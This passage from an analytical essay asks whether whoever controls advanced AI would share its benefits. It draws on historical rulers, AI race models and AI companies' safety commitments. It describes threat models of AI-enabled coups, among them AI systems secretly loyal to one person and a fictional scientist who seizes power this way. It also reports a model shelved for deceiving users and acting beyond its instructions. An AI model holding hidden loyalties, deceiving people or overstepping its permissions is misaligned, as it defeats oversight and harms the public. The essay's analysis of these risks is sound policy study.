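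Insecurity is another possible explanation, since a new revolutionary government has many enemies. The risk was highest just after the revolution, but it rose again after about six years in office, and leaders who had ruled for 10 to 25 years remained more dangerous than others. Even long-serving rulers can have rivals, though. Van der Maat points out in *Genocidal Consolidation* that in roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, the victims lived in territory that the killers already controlled securely. Depriving guerrillas of local support can't explain those killings, which van der Maat links to rivalry within the ruling elite.

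Kim found the clearest difference between revolutionaries with an *exclusionary ideology*, a doctrine that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people, and those without one. Revolutionaries with such an ideology had about seven and a half times the odds of starting a mass killing that ordinary leaders had. Those without one had 1.8 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. The Bolsheviks called wealthier peasants enemies of the people and tried to destroy them as a class. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy in Cambodia, later told an interviewer, "Ours was a clean regime," and blamed enemy spies for its failure.

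In the goodwill model, such a doctrine gives one group a negative weight but still allows real concern for everyone else. Selection may still play a part, because a movement with a murderous doctrine tends to promote believers. The classification also exaggerates the link somewhat, because it partly reflects what leaders did with power as well as how they won it. In Kim's data, a leader counts as revolutionary only if the new government made drastic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership or the official ideology.

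For AI, these results suggest looking at what would-be controllers want to build and whom they think it is for, as well as how harshly they treat competitors. The results are less informative about people with no political programme.

### Leopold II

Leopold II of Belgium is evidence that contests for power do not entirely explain cruel rule. He inherited the throne from his father in 1865 without having to defeat anybody. In Belgium, the constitution required a minister to countersign his official acts. During his reign, parliament restricted child labour and gave every adult man the vote, although wealthier and better-educated men received extra votes.

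In 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium also became the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, in central Africa, which was about 75 times the size of Belgium. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They took hostages, burned villages, and killed or mutilated people who resisted or fell short of their quotas. Estimates of the dead run into the millions but vary widely because nobody had taken a census. In 1908, after an international campaign, the Belgian state took the Congo away from him.

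Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, so his character can't explain why they fared so differently. Belgium had a parliament, newspapers and voters who could oppose him, while the Congolese had no such power over him. He never visited them, and they were foreigners whom many Europeans of the time considered inferior.

Leopold inherited his throne, but he spent years looking for a colony and outmanoeuvred several governments to get one. Of the many European kings who inherited thrones, he was the one who acquired a vast private territory, so ambition helped to select the ruler of the Congo.

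Insecurity explains little of Leopold's abuses in the Congo, because no rival was threatening to kill him, and he remained king of Belgium when he lost the colony. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* attributes the abuses to greed for rubber, and its author Seth Herd argues that a controller with superintelligent AI would not need to mistreat anyone to get resources. But Leopold could have lived in luxury without any rubber. He spent much of the profit on monuments, parks and palaces in Belgium and always had another one planned, so he resembles the controller whose project can absorb any amount of money.

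### Rivals and harmless people

Killing rivals is weaker evidence about a ruler's generosity than it first appears. Suppose a new sultan has 19 brothers and thinks each has a 5% chance of one day overthrowing and killing him. Together, they give him a 62% chance of being killed. If he kills them all, he kills the last one to remove only a 5% risk, which implies that he values that brother's life at less than a twentieth of his own.

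That is very little regard for a brother, but sharing that takes little from the controller requires far less. In the goodwill model, A = 0.01 was enough to make everyone rich. That weight is spread over eight billion people, so each counts for roughly a trillionth as much as the controller. A man could kill all his brothers and still care about strangers far more than that. The killings put an upper limit on his goodwill, but they don't show that he cares about anyone at all.

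Men who killed for a throne gave stipends and rich districts to harmless relatives, which is some evidence that they could be generous when it was safe. But the recipients were family, and supporting a few dozen princes cost an empire almost nothing. Leopold's treatment of the Congolese shows how badly a ruler can treat strangers who pose no threat, at least when he wants their labour, though a ruler with obedient machines would not have that motive.

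The same families hardly ever agreed to share power. In 1481 the Ottoman prince Jem offered to split the empire with his brother Bayezid II, who went to war instead. The Mughals discussed at least five partitions between 1657 and 1709, and none of them lasted. In 1707 one of Aurangzeb's sons proposed in verse taking everything up to the palace roof and leaving his brother everything above it. This history gives some reason to expect that a controller of AI would hand out money, but almost no reason to expect that the controller would share control.

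Much also depends on whom the winner regards as a rival. The Ottomans counted only males who could inherit the throne, though these included infants. With AI, the category would be harder to limit, since any engineer who knew how to build a competing system might look dangerous, as might any government with its own computers. If the controller's AI could reliably stop both, far fewer people would have to die for the controller to feel safe.

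## Whether the AI race rewards developers with the fewest commitments

AI companies are racing to finish first, and promises can slow them down. A *binding commitment* is a promise about safety or sharing that its maker would find damaging or legally difficult to break. For example, a company that has committed to securing each model before training the next may lose to a rival that has promised nothing. If such commitments slow companies down, the race may favour whoever made the fewest, even if all the competitors have much the same character.

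### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

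How far a team will cut safety depends on how much it minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams settles on

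s = μ/(en)

or on total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two bitter enemies with μ = 1 would each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
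| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team needs to worry only about the runner-up, so it skimps on precautions in a close race and takes full precautions when it is far ahead.

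Extra teams can also lower the risk. Suppose ability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Later papers reach different conclusions about whether racing makes sense. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because coming second is worth so little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

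The most capable team wins in all three columns of the table. Because the teams want the same things and react to competition in the same way, the race makes the winner less careful but doesn't favour teams that were already careless. It could have a selection effect only if the teams differed before it began, for example in what they had promised.

### A promise that costs speed

Suppose that two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and m. One has made a binding commitment that costs it b in speed, and the other has promised nothing. The committed team wins only if it is more capable than its rival by more than b. If we draw every pair of capabilities as a point in a square with sides of length m, the committed team's victories fill a triangle whose two shorter sides have length m − b. Its chance of winning is the triangle's share of the square:

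P = (1 − b/m)²/2

With b = 0.3 and m = 1, the committed team wins about 25% of the time. With m = 5, the same promise leaves it with a 44% chance, close to the 50% it would have had without one. A small handicap often decides the race when teams are nearly equal, but when they differ greatly in talent, money and computers, the better team usually wins even if it has made a promise, so selection against promises is weak.

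The effect is larger with more competitors. If four teams out of five keep a promise that sets them back by 0.3, the fifth wins 50% of the time when m = 1 and 26% of the time when m = 5, compared with 20% if all five kept it.

Nobody has measured b or m for AI companies, but the leading companies seem close enough for a few weeks to matter. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed", including three in September 2026.

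It also matters whether safety work slows a team throughout the race or delays it once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds in which careful teams give up some payoff and move more slowly than careless ones, so they fall further behind each round. A team that works at 90% of its rival's speed needs 40 months to do what the rival does in 36, whereas a single month of extra testing adds a month however long the race lasts. But careless teams in that model risk having an accident, which may put some of them out of a long race before they can win it.

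### Promises to share the winnings

A promise to give away future profits may barely slow an AI developer down, because it requires no extra tests and leaves no computers idle. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. These are profits a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy, so a company that never had one would owe nothing.

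The clause could still slow a company down by putting off investors. Suppose it takes half of all annual profits above $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of world output, and that an investor expects the company to earn either $20 billion a year or $3 trillion. The clause reduces expected profits by about 4% if the investor gives the larger figure a 0.1% chance, and by 27% if the investor gives it a 5% chance. So the clause costs the company more as investors come to think a windfall more likely. A company short of money will then be tempted to drop it.

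On the other hand, a team that will receive part of a rival's winnings has less reason to fear losing. In the race model, that lowers e and makes everyone more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) added the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that companies would gain by joining in a wide range of cases. *Democratising AI* (2023) mentions that such a pledge also lets a company demonstrate its commitment to the common good.

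### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise when it set up its for-profit arm in March 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft still invested a few months later. Investors gave up little by accepting the cap, because a hundredfold return is very large and few people in 2019 expected OpenAI to exceed it.

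Five years later, investors did object to the cap on their profits. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and in 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut its investment by many billions if the restructuring was late. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

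OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does fairly well and much less if it does extremely well. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $130 billion under the new arrangement. If OpenAI paid out $100 trillion, the nonprofit would get $99 trillion under the caps and $26 trillion under the new arrangement, or somewhat more with the extra shares. The cheap-sharing argument concerns the second case, where the promise lost most of its value.

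But 26% is far more than the 1% that Scott Alexander's argument required after 100-fold growth, and $26 trillion would give everyone on Earth more than $3,000. Whether they get that much depends on the foundation's directors, who may have other plans for the money, and on how far new share issues dilute the stake.

The cap's legal force also mattered. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Competition for capital weakened the promise, but OpenAI had to give the nonprofit something valuable in return.

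### Promises about safety

Anthropic's safety promise had no such legal protection. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

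Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It called this a "collective action problem", because if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

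Anthropic's reasoning, which closely resembles the argument about selection, is that a careful company that stops will lose, so it should not promise to stop. The weakness of this reasoning is that any competitor can use it, including one that never meant to be careful. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had put it at a disadvantage.

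In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had met its third level of safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", activating them in May 2025. It expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet. For example, the policy institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

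Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that none of them will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. When all its competitors have strong precautions, it also promises to delay if necessary to match them.

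In the two-team race, an unconditional promise makes a team more likely to lose when the race is close. Suppose the team instead keeps its promise only when it is ahead by more than b. It then wins 50% of the time, so the race no longer selects against it, but if it wins a close race, it has probably dropped the promise. With b = 0.3, it keeps the promise in only 49% of its victories when m = 1 and in 88% when m = 5.

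Critics objected to the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic has since tried to reassure critics by saying, in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time when the pressure to continue will be greatest.

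OpenAI slowed its own work in August 2026 to keep a safety promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

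GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so its delay was probably a matter of weeks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

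Ordinary commercial caution could explain why OpenAI shelved the model, although a company that cared only about speed would have found a way to release it. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or uses their apps without permission, and OpenAI already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. Shelving a product also doesn't necessarily slow the race for control, since a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. The pause in training is better evidence of restraint, because training is how a company gets ahead.

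### Promises about use

Anthropic's restrictions on what customers may do with its models have hurt it more. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (AiSeek, *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review*, 2026). Its terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic refused to relax them. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

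Anthropic's competitors gained immediately from the government's move against it. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the move, in late February 2026. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon was objecting to something other than the limits, such as a supplier claiming the right to enforce them.

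Two courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the measures were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one in a separate, narrower case. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

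The lost contract was small for a company whose sales were running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The ban on contractors could cost the company far more, because many large American companies do some work for the military.

A powerful customer excluded one developer for keeping a restriction, a reason that had little to do with speed. In the two-team race, a promise lowers a team's chances gradually, but a government can remove a team from an important part of the contest altogether. If control of advanced AI depends on the armed forces, a promise to refuse certain orders could reduce a developer's chances of winning more than any other promise.

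### When a promise helps

So far b has been a loss of speed, but a promise can also make a team faster by attracting staff or customers, which makes b negative. If the gain in speed is 0.1 and m = 1, the committed team wins about 60% of the time.

OpenAI's early promises of openness seem to have helped it recruit people whom it kept after it stopped publishing so freely. When it started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, told Wired the next year that competitors had offered him two or three times his market value, and that the offers had put him off. By 2023, OpenAI was withholding the technical details of GPT-4, partly because of competition.

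Safety promises can also win staff from competitors. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

The evidence on sales is weaker. Claude rose to the top of the free chart in Apple's American app store during the dispute with the Pentagon, so some customers apparently liked the refusal, although the publicity alone would have brought in others. The accounting firm KPMG has since made Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees, but it may have valued caution or just wanted a good model.

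A law can remove the disadvantage by holding every developer to the same commitment. If b applies to both teams, neither falls behind. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish such frameworks. But publishing a framework is much less of a burden than pausing. In a policy statement, OpenAI says it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which would cover pausing if governments agreed on them and enforced them.

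### From promises to goodwill

Competition has changed AI companies' promises more than it has driven out the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still near the front, but OpenAI has weakened its promise about sharing and Anthropic has weakened its promise about pausing. This differs from the selection effect in the original objection, because the people in charge may care about others as much as they did before.

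Even a race that strongly favoured uncommitted teams might select only weakly against goodwill. Suppose that 95% of leaders who make a costly promise have a positive goodwill weight, as do 85% of those who refuse. These percentages are invented, but the real gap is probably smaller, since founders can refuse for sensible reasons or sign for publicity. If committed and uncommitted teams each won half the time, 10% of controllers would have no goodwill. If committed teams won only 25% of the time, as they do when b = 0.3 and m = 1, the figure would be 12.5%.

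Losing the promise itself could matter more than that difference. An enforceable windfall clause would be most valuable in the 10% or so of cases where the winner has no goodwill, because that winner would share only if forced to, while one with some goodwill might share without having signed anything. This assumes that courts could still enforce the clause against someone who controlled the most powerful AI.

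## What different routes to control of AI would select for

The chief executive of a company that wins the race to build advanced AI would still face a government with an army, and a president or a general might use the company's systems to take control of the country first. These people reach their positions through different contests, so the controller's likely character depends partly on which of them takes control.

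### What supporters did to past rulers

Everyone who has seized a state so far has needed many people's help, which affected both who won and how the winner behaved. People who have a choice tend not to help someone they find openly cruel. Helpers also expect a reward, so even rulers with no goodwill have had to share with an inner circle and usually an army.

Needing supporters could also make leaders worse. Hayek thought that a mass following rewards whoever offers it an enemy to hate. Ottoman sultans killed harmless brothers because soldiers might have rallied to one of them. A controller who depended on nobody would have less reason to stir up hatred or kill potential rivals.

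Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could remove the need for human help. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

One danger is that a leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Human employees can refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Once they are gone, the leader no longer needs their good opinion, so a reputation for decency matters much less. But the leader has to get the systems installed while people can still object, so being trusted helps.

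AI systems could also appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. This route would favour people who can deceive close colleagues for years. They would resemble the patient, self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann expect questionnaires to miss.

Finally, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. The AI would then supply the political judgement that a usurper used to need, so a mediocre politician with access to it could beat a brilliant one without it. Winning would depend less on talent and more on holding the right job at the right time.

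A leader who needed human allies during a takeover could replace them with AI afterwards. Allies who foresaw this would want a guarantee, but they would have no way to enforce one. Aurangzeb, for example, promised his brother Murad a large part of the Mughal Empire in a signed contract, and later had him executed.

All this would happen late in a leader's career. People in high office when such AI arrives will have risen while they still needed other people, so the studies of managers and politicians remain a reasonable guide to who will be in a position to take control, though a much poorer guide to which of them would do it.

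### Three offices and a slower route

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Someone could also gradually gain control through ownership or law, without a coup.

| Route | What the person has already won | Whom they must still persuade or deceive | What that rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Investors, skilled staff and a compliant board | Employees, auditors and the government | Secrecy and a taste for risk |
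| Head of state | An election or a struggle within a party | Voters, judges, legislators and officials | Popular appeal and a believable justification |
| Military official | Decades of promotions | Fellow officers | Nerve, good standing and skill at bluffing |
| Gradual accumulation | An early stake in AI or a lasting majority | Customers, investors and lawmakers | Patience, reinvestment and luck |

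In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a president could take every step toward control "in plain sight". Presidents already command the armed forces, so they can present a demand for obedient military AI as a routine order. Each step may look lawful, and a president could take all of them without deciding to commit an obvious crime. Today, leaders who dismantle the checks on their power need a cause that supporters can believe in, which makes it harder to grab power brazenly. If AI did the supporters' work, leaders would need such a cause only until the systems were in place.

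Davidson thinks the risk is very large in fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, because their leaders already hold much of the power they would need. Those leaders rose in systems where opponents could do little to stop a ruthless competitor. The leaders closest to full control may therefore also be the ones most strongly selected for ruthlessness.

The head of a company has no such authority over an army and would have to act in secret. Somebody might find the evidence years later, when better tests exist. Davidson thinks an executive might balk at doing something "really egregious", or that new checks on companies might make it hard by then. He roughly estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but calls the figure "very made up".

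Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another deterrent, which is that an executive who can build an AI with hidden loyalties has reason to worry that it also has loyalties hidden from the executive. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of this, a coup might put an AI that nobody controls in charge of the world. Davidson was not convinced, because companies may release AI widely despite such a risk, and adding a secret loyalty might not increase it much. He agreed, though, that worrying about the risk would make a company more hesitant.

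If Filan is even partly right, the corporate route selects against people who take the dangers of AI seriously. It would favour reckless people and people with unlimited ambitions, because they would accept a low chance of success.

Military officers have the most experience of coups. According to Forethought, they and other elites carried out more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect other soldiers to go along with it. This favors officers who can make a minority look like a majority, which takes nerve and some skill at bluffing but no particular cruelty. In Kim's data on mass killing, leaders who took power by coup were not clearly more dangerous than ordinary ones, although the estimate was very imprecise.

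Society has sometimes restrained the winners of coups. Davidson mentions Ghana, where the military returned power to civilians after the public became widely dissatisfied with its rule. Officers needed civilians to keep the country running, but officers with AI systems that could do the civilians' work might not need to return any power.

### Opportunists

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think many powerful people would take control only if an easy chance came along. If so, the difficulty of a takeover affects what kind of person attempts one.

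Suppose that 40% of the people with an opportunity to take control would do so if it were easy, but only 5% if it were hard, and that willingness to do so correlates at 0.3 with a dark trait. In the easy case, about 4% of those who took control would be more than two standard deviations above average on that trait, compared with 2.3% of people in general. In the hard case, 7% or 8% would be.

A coup that takes years of plotting selects more strongly for dark traits than one that takes a few instructions to a machine. By making takeovers easier, AI could make the typical usurper more ordinary, but it would also produce many more usurpers. Out of every 1,000 people with the opportunity, about 16 would both be past the two-SD mark for dark traits and take control in the easy case, compared with about 4 in the hard case.

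Safeguards would do the reverse. There would be fewer usurpers, but their average character would be worse. Forethought recommends, for example, that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers. Such rules would also make accomplices necessary again. A would-be controller who needs the support of five other officials has to seem trustworthy to all of them, and any of them can refuse or report the plan.

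### Whether AI rewards different traits

Davidson, writing earlier for Forethought, argued that people willing to take over the world are more likely to have dark traits, and history gives some support to the idea that a global dictator would probably be manipulative and even sadistic. The opposing view is that history may mislead us about AI, because taking control through AI might require less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate people than a revolution did, and more understanding of the technology and the stakes. The winner's values might then be no worse than the average person's.

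People on this side add that the winner shouldn't be compared with an ideal ruler, because most people's values also fall well short of ideal. The argument that sharing would require little sacrifice relies on an even lower standard, since the controller needs only some goodwill and a limit to their other ambitions. Many people with mediocre values would meet that standard.

The case from history is stronger for manipulativeness, which is useful in most struggles for power, than for sadism, which helps mainly where terror works. Narcissism is harder to judge. Althaus and Baumann take the enormous resources that Hitler, Mao and Stalin spent on personality cults as a sign of colossal narcissism, but a cult also helps a ruler keep millions of followers obedient. A controller who didn't need followers would build a cult only out of vanity, so whether they built one would show which explanation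 was right.

Even a ruler who loves dominating people may not want them to suffer. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that Putin probably loves adoration and the respect he can demand, but that neither requires his admirers to suffer, and their suffering would probably spoil his enjoyment slightly. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want after learning much more and thinking it through. The argument is plausible for admirers, but it is less reassuring about people who refuse to admire him, because a ruler who demands respect has to decide how to treat them.

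If technical foresight does help people win control of AI, the race may select less for dark traits, since ability had little to do with cheating among the Indian and Danish students. For example, if the correlation between success and a dark trait fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the share of 1-in-1,000 winners more than two standard deviations above average on that trait would fall from 7% to 3%, close to the rate in the general population.

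But the people who understand AI best do not always control it. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, lost the 2023 struggle over the company to Altman, who had the support of the staff and Microsoft. Dario Amodei, by contrast, was a researcher before he ran Anthropic. Technical skill can bring someone to the top of an AI company, but keeping control also takes allies.

AI may also make its controller's own foresight unnecessary. A president with exclusive access to excellent AI advisers doesn't need to understand the technology or be a gifted schemer. Davidson told AXRP that he had been surprised by experiments in which AI systems were about as persuasive as the best humans. He expected skill at strategic planning to come later, because it is harder to train. As AI supplies more of these skills, the outcome depends less on the contestants' own skills and more on who holds the right position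 and who is willing to use it, and willingness is the factor most closely tied to character.

A contest that rewards foresight would favour people who think about the stakes, which may not be reassuring either. Someone who thinks early and often about controlling whole galaxies is more likely to have a plan for all of them, and so less likely to share more as they get richer. But the contest would also favour people who think about the stakes because they want billions of people to live well.

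AI probably weakens selection for the skills of a demagogue or a guerrilla commander. Whether it weakens selection for callousness depends on the last step in taking control. If that step requires deliberately betraying colleagues or voters, the contest will still filter out people who can't bring themselves to do it, however technical the earlier stages were.

### Altruists who won't grab power

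The cheap-sharing argument assumes that some people with goodwill will end up with considerable power. Some altruists may never gain it, because they won't deceive a board or defy a court as a ruthless rival might, even when they are sure they would use the power well.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people in a position to seize control, 90 are generous and 10 are callous. A tenth of the generous people would break the law to do it, as would half of the callous ones. The usurpers would then be nine generous people and five callous ones, so callous people would make up 36% of the usurpers but only 10% of the original group. Most of the usurpers would still be generous, but the other 81 generous people would not be among them because they would not break the law.

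Losing them matters even if one of the nine wins, because each of the nine is willing to override other people's rights for a good cause. Such a controller might give everyone a fortune and still refuse them any say in how they are governed.

One reply is that people often gain power because others trust them with it. The former students Anderson studied had more power at work if their colleagues found them generous. A government that set up a single national AI project would have good reason to choose a director with a clean record, which would give a scrupulous candidate an advantage over a known schemer.

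A trusted appointee may not stay trustworthy, though. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, the American government puts a scientist in charge of such a project. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes the AI secretly loyal to himself, and he later seizes power when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. He need not have been callous when he was appointed. He could have been a decent man who came to believe that nobody else was safe with the technology.

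A director who remains scrupulous would presumably leave the courts and the legislature able to overrule the project, so the country would have no single controller and would not depend on the director's generosity. That would be a good result, but it means that trustworthy appointees are mostly missing from the cases where people would need to rely on the argument that a controller will share because sharing requires little sacrifice. They could still become controllers if control came to them lawfully.

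### Control that nobody seizes

A person or a small group could gain control without a coup. A company with the best AI can use its profits to buy more chips, improve its systems and lobby for rules that hold back competitors. A government can use AI to fully exercise legal powers it already has but has lacked the staff to use. It may also come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies. Forethought compares this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens.

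Nobody has to break the law on this route, so the last step doesn't filter out law-abiding people. Selection happens through many small decisions about whether to accept a little more influence, and most people accept. An owner who gets rich this way may have been early, lucky or the child of someone who was. Such owners should therefore be closer to average in character than people who plot a coup.

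Power may also end up with a more varied set of people if it goes to owners of capital. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that people who seize power together, such as employees of one AI company, are likely to be similar, while owners of capital probably differ more. If each of ten owners had an independent 10% chance of being very generous, the chance that at least one was would be about 65%, compared with 10% if all ten thought exactly alike.

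While several companies still compete, outsiders may benefit even if no one is generous. Davidson expects rival American companies to cut the price of the AI services they sell abroad. A dictator who controlled all those companies could make them charge as much as foreigners could pay.

But slow accumulation also selects against generosity, because people who give money away lose the growth on it. Suppose two founders each have a stake that returns 20% a year. One keeps everything and after ten years has about six times the original fortune. The other gives away a tenth of what they have at the end of each year and finishes with about twice the original. If control depends on the size of a fortune, the founder who gave early has less control. A founder who plans to give on a vast scale therefore has a reason to wait, and will have been extremely rich and powerful for years before anyone learns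 whether they will follow through.

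## What holding power does to empathy and restraint

Holding power could reduce the goodwill a controller starts with, or add to it. A founder who plans to give away a fortune later, or a general who takes control with good intentions, has to stay willing to share through years of being rich and obeyed. Studies of who gains power can't show whether they would stay willing, because those studies examine how people are selected, not how holding power changes them.

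### Why power might loosen restraint

Many experiments on the subject grew out of a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). In their theory, people with power have plenty of what they want and face little interference, so they seek rewards and act on their impulses. People without power face threats and punishment, so they watch others closely and restrain themselves. For example, a clerk may get in trouble for misjudging the boss's mood, while the boss can misjudge the clerk's without consequence. The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will think less about what others see and feel.

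The three psychologists describe an unpublished experiment in which one student in each group of three, picked at random, graded the other two. When an experimenter brought in a plate of five cookies, the graders were more likely than the others to take a second one, and they chewed with their mouths open more often.

If power loosens restraint, as the theory holds, it should free people to act on generous impulses as well as greedy ones. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and let them choose their share of a set of tasks, leaving the rest to someone else. In the professor's chair, students who tended to think about other people's needs took on more of the work, and students who kept track of what others owed them took on less.

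Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson also expected power to loosen restraint less in people who have to answer for their conduct or might lose their position. If they were right, power would loosen restraint most in a controller who was safe from every rival and answered to nobody.

### Letters on foreheads and a sarcastic email

The best-known test of whether power dulls empathy is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Adam Galinsky and colleagues. In one experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it as if they were reading it themselves, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

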